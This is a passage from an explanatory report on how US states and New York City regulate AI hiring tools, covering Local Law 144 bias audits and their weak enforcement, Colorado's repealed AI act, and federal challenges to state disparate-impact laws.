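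Another California suit relies on consumer-reporting laws, which were written for credit and background checks and give people rights to notice and to correct mistakes. Applicants accuse Eightfold AI of building reports on them without their knowledge, from unverified outside sources, and ranking them by their "likelihood of success", according to HR Dive. Under these laws, they don't have to prove that any group did worse. If they win, applicants could find out that software had scored them and see its assessment. Someone like Mobley had to guess at this from the time on a rejection email.

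## Can states and cities replace federal enforcement?

President Trump's order against disparate-impact enforcement binds only federal officials. States have their own discrimination laws and agencies to enforce them. According to Epstein Becker Green, a law firm that represents employers, New York and New Jersey expanded disparate-impact liability in December 2025 and cited the president's order as a reason. Illinois has also written the doctrine into statute. California, Colorado, Connecticut, Massachusetts and Minnesota already recognised it.

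Several states and New York City also regulate hiring software. Some of their laws forbid software with discriminatory results. Others require employers to test the software or tell applicants about it, and leave discriminatory results to ordinary discrimination law. The table shows the laws as of December 2026.

| Law | What the employer must do | Do unintended effects count? | Who enforces it | Penalty |
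|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 (enforced since July 2023) | Get an independent audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates | The audit must measure them, but no result is forbidden | The city's consumer and worker protection department | $500 to $1,500 per violation per day |
| California, regulations on automated decisions (October 2025) | Avoid systems that discriminate, and keep their data for four years | Yes | Civil Rights Department; private suits | Remedies under the state's discrimination law |
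| New Jersey, disparate-impact rules (December 2025) | Justify practices that have a disparate impact, including automated ones | Yes | Division on Civil Rights; private suits | Remedies under the state's discrimination law |
| Illinois, HB 3773 (January 2026) | Tell workers when AI is used in employment decisions, and avoid discriminatory uses | Yes | Department of Human Rights; private suits | Remedies under the state's discrimination law |
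| Connecticut, SB 5 (October 2026) | Notify applicants before the decision, from October 2027 | Yes, under existing discrimination law | Attorney general for notices; civil rights commission and courts for discrimination | For notices, consumer-protection fines, with a possible 60 days to comply first for violations up to the end of 2027 |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 (January 2027) | Notify people, explain adverse decisions and offer human review | Yes, under existing discrimination law | Attorney general | Consumer-protection fines, usually after 60 days to comply until 2030 |

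### Laws against discriminatory results

New Jersey's rules are the closest to federal disparate-impact law. They don't depend on a definition of artificial intelligence, so the parcel company would have to justify its crate test and its résumé ranker in the same way.

Illinois amended its Human Rights Act to require notice and prohibit discriminatory uses of AI in employment decisions, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). The ban covers uses with a discriminatory effect, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026), so a worker doesn't have to show that anyone intended to discriminate.

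California's regulators took the view that existing law already covered software. According to PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026), they warned that employers stay liable for discriminatory decisions even when AI makes or heavily influences them. Under the state's regulations, evidence that an employer tested its software for bias, or failed to, is relevant to a claim or a defence.

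Connecticut adopted a similar approach. *Connecticut's AI Responsibility and Transparency Act* (Schwartz, 2026) explains that an employer there can't defend itself by blaming the software, but the state's civil rights commission or a court may consider how good and how recent its tests were, what they found and what the employer did about it. If the parcel company compared 20 versions of its ranker and chose one with a small disparity, that would help it in Connecticut, though it wouldn't guarantee protection. If it found a large disparity and did nothing, the test could count against it.

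### New York City's audit law

In 2021, New York City's council passed Local Law 144, which bars employers from using an automated tool to assess candidates for a job in the city unless an independent auditor has examined the tool within the past year. The auditor calculates the selection rate and impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and combinations such as Black women. The employer must publish a summary of the audit. It must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

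New York City's law on automated hiring tools requires a bias audit but doesn't set a score that a tool must reach. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), employers don't have to take any particular action because of an audit's results, though other discrimination laws still apply. The department enforces only the audit and notice requirements, and refers discrimination complaints to the city's human rights commission.

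*The Rules of the City of New York* includes an example audit of software that scores applicants for "culture fit". In the example, 25 percent of Asian women score above the median, compared with 75 percent of Hispanic men, which gives an impact ratio of 0.33. An employer could publish these figures and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144.

In the other example, a tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants and 170 of 390 Black applicants. The impact ratio is 0.84, above the four-fifths threshold. But the gap is about 2.6 standard deviations by the formula for z given earlier, which most federal courts would consider significant. The city doesn't require auditors to calculate this, but it requires employers to publish the number of applicants and the selection rates, so a lawyer could do the calculation from a web page without first suing to get the records.

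The published figures can still mislead. When a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. Suppose 2,500 men and 2,500 women apply for the parcel company's dispatcher jobs in New York, and 1,300 of the men and 1,200 of the women score above the median. The impact ratio is 0.92. But suppose the company's recruiters read only the top 500 résumés, 350 from men and 150 from women. The impact ratio for being read is 0.43, and an audit that treated the ranker as a scoring tool would not have to report it.

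The audits may also combine data from employers that used the same tool for different kinds of jobs. Bommasani and colleagues point out that this hides gaps at individual positions, as it did in the pymetrics data. Auditors don't have to examine age or disability, so a Local Law 144 audit would not help the age claim against Workday.

### Which employers have to comply?

The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way. Employers using the same ranker can therefore have different duties. If the parcel company gives the ranker's score the same weight as an applicant's experience, it can decide that it doesn't need an audit. The law also leaves out software that searches for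 candidates who haven't applied for a particular job, which probably excludes some uses of tools like Workday's Fetch.

Early evidence suggested that few employers thought the law applied to them, or that few complied. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students check the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would, about five months after enforcement began. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5 percent) and notices from 13 (about 3 percent).

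These figures don't show how many employers broke the law. An employer without a published audit might use no such tool, might have decided that its tool wasn't covered, or might have done an audit and kept it private. Outsiders can't tell which is true, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

An employer might prefer to break the law because the largest fine for one continuing violation is $547,500 a year, while a published audit showing a large gap could lead to a more expensive discrimination suit. An employer with a ratio of 0.6 has a strong reason not to post it, which may be why nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8. The published audits therefore probably make the software look better than it is.

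For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected the audits that employers, vendors and auditors had published by early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central list. Only about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies had an audit, although more than 98 percent used applicant tracking software. Much of that software may fall outside the law, so the gap may overstate non-compliance.

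Most of the published results didn't suggest a violation of the four-fifths rule. But many audits lacked the sex or race of some applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues show that the tools could often have fallen below four-fifths if those people had been included. Some employers had also replaced the previous year's audit with a new one at the same web address, so an applicant rejected while the old audit was posted might be unable to find the figures that applied to her.

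### The Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how New York City had enforced Local Law 144 between July 2023 and June 2025. It concluded that enforcement was "ineffective". The city relied on complaints, so the auditors tried to file some through 311, the city's general helpline. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75 percent of the test calls never reached the department responsible. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

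The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and how employers posted the results. The department hadn't followed its own formal procedure for these reviews or consulted the city's technology office, which could have helped.

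The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why it received so few complaints, to create a process for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate the potential violations the auditors had found.

This refusal leaves the main weakness in place. Applicants are best placed to complain, but they usually learn about the software from the notice. An employer that ignores the law sends no notice, so its applicants usually don't know they have anything to complain about. Better call handling will help the department deal with employers that comply badly, but it won't do much to find those that don't comply at all. Timko and Schmidt's firm sells audits of this kind and has an interest in stricter enforcement, but the department's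 reply, as they describe it, doesn't offer another way to find those employers.

WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that Mayor Zohran Mamdani has since increased the department's budget and staff, and that it has a new research and analytics division. Its commissioner, Sam Levine, ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden. In the autumn he described a strategy on AI that emphasised enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. But he has also given priority to prices, subscriptions and customer service, so investigators will have to divide their time between those areas and hiring software. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) separately orders a study of how automated tools affect employees.

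### Colorado's repeal

In May 2024 Colorado passed what was then the most ambitious state law on AI. It would have required companies that build or use high-risk systems, including hiring tools, to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, intentional or not. It would have gone further than disparate-impact law, because a company could have violated the Colorado law by failing to look for a disparity, before any applicant sued.

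Colorado's AI act never took effect. The legislature postponed it from February to June 2026, then introduced a replacement on May 1 and passed it on May 12. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on May 14 (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The new law eliminates the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026).

The remaining requirements are mostly about information. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), an employer must tell applicants when software materially influences a hiring decision. If the employer rejects an applicant, it has 30 days to describe in plain language what the software did. The applicant can correct false personal data and ask a person to reconsider the decision.

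Suppose the parcel company's ranker gives a woman a low score because it read a two-year career gap as five years. From January 2027 she could find the error and have it corrected, which federal law doesn't let her do. But if the ranker marks down everyone with a career gap, and most of those people are women, her data are correct, so there is nothing to fix. She might persuade the recruiter to read her résumé, but she won't learn how women as a group fared.

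The act doesn't let her sue over a missing notice. If she sues for discrimination under existing law, the act sets out how to divide the fault between the employer and the vendor. It also voids contract clauses that would make someone else pay for a party's own discriminatory use of the software (Holland & Knight, 2026), so a vendor can't use its contract to shift the cost of its own discrimination to its customers. The act doesn't settle whether a vendor is legally an employer's agent, the question in the Workday case, but it makes losing on that question more expensive for vendors.

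### Federal moves against state AI laws

The federal government had targeted the old Colorado law before its repeal. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, which told the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered too burdensome, and tied some federal broadband money to that list. The order cited Colorado's act as an example, saying its ban on algorithmic discrimination might force AI models to produce false results.

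xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged the Colorado act in court. The case was still pending when the state replaced the law, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that it could delay the replacement too. Federal pressure probably contributed to the repeal, but it wasn't the only cause. Lowenstein Sandler also mentions significant criticism from industry, and the legislators weren't closely divided. The replacement passed by 57 votes to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate.

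An executive order can't cancel a state law. That takes an act of Congress or a court ruling, and a court needs a legal ground, such as a conflict with a federal statute or the Constitution. Laws that regulate AI by name are the easiest to attack under the December order. New Jersey's rules are harder to describe as AI regulation, because they apply equally to software, lifting tests and diploma requirements.

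States' general discrimination laws face a separate threat. Trump's April 2025 order on disparate impact told the Attorney General to consider whether federal law overrides state disparate-impact laws, or whether those laws are unconstitutional. Title VII helps the states because it leaves their discrimination laws in force unless they require or allow something Title VII forbids. The Justice Department would have to extend Scalia's argument in *Ricci* to the states and show that their laws force employers to discriminate by race. If the Supreme Court agreed, state disparate-impact laws on race would be open to challenge along with Title VII, because the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection also binds the states. State disparate-impact laws on age and disability would be much safer.

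### What state agencies can do

State civil rights agencies have many of the EEOC's weaknesses. They also depend mainly on complaints, and applicants generally can't see the pass rates that would reveal a disparate impact. Many of these agencies investigate charges under contract with the EEOC, which pays them for the ones they complete. Now that the EEOC has stopped investigating disparate impact, a state agency that continues may have to pay for the work itself.

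A March 2025 complaint shows how such a case might reach a state agency. The American Civil Liberties Union of Colorado filed it with the state's civil rights agency and the EEOC on behalf of a deaf Indigenous woman who had sought a promotion at Intuit, a software company. It alleged that an automated video interview on a platform from the vendor HireVue had put her at a disadvantage. Both companies denied the allegations. She had more to tell the agency than most applicants would, because she knew that the interview was automated and had asked for captions beforehand. Someone whose résumé got a low score overnight would have had much less to report.

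A single state's agency can also examine only part of the effect of a vendor's software. The 200 employers described earlier share a tool that shows a gap of 7.1 standard deviations when their records are combined. If they were spread evenly over 20 states, each state's agency could collect the records of 500 men and 500 women, and the expected gap would be about 1.6 standard deviations, too small for most courts. Agencies could pool their records, and California is large enough for its agency to find many gaps alone. But the EEOC could have collected the records of all 200 employers with one set of investigations.

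Employers that hire in many states face different requirements in each one. Local Law 144 covers jobs based at least partly in a New York City office and remote jobs tied to one. If the parcel company's dispatchers work in Newark, the company needs no audit but must be ready to justify its ranker under New Jersey's rules. If it opens an office in Hartford, it will have to give the notices Connecticut requires from October 2027. Many companies will probably find it simpler to meet the strictest requirements everywhere. Others may switch off a feature in the states that regulate it and keep using it elsewhere, which would leave applicants in states without such laws no better protected.

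### Broad duties and thin enforcement

New York City has come closest to repeating the federal pattern. Local Law 144 applies to any covered tool that helps screen candidates, but the city department that enforces it relied on complaints and received few. Unlike the EEOC, which had the power to challenge a disparity, the department can't do so under this law, even when an employer publishes the disparity on its own website.

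Colorado's and Connecticut's laws limit enforcement by design. Only the state attorney general can enforce the notice rules, and a company caught violating them may have 60 days to comply before being sued. This is reasonable while employers are learning new rules, but an employer that expects a warning first has less reason to comply early. Proskauer describes Connecticut's act as narrower than Colorado's, though it applies to employers that do business in the state and use hiring algorithms on applicants there.

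California, Illinois and New Jersey have a better chance of avoiding the pattern, because rejected applicants can sue under their laws. Unlike Title VII, California's and New Jersey's statutes don't cap damages, which may make these cases more attractive to private lawyers. It is too early to judge the results of the three states' software rules, since the oldest has been in force for only 14 months and discrimination cases often take years.

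Connecticut's notices could make private suits easier to bring even if the attorney general rarely enforces them. According to Schwartz, employers must give applicants certain information before the decision, including the software's trade name, the kinds of personal data it uses and where the data come from. Employers may withhold trade secrets, but they must say so and explain the legal basis. An applicant in Hartford in late 2027 should know which product scored her, and her lawyer could look for other people who received the same notice.
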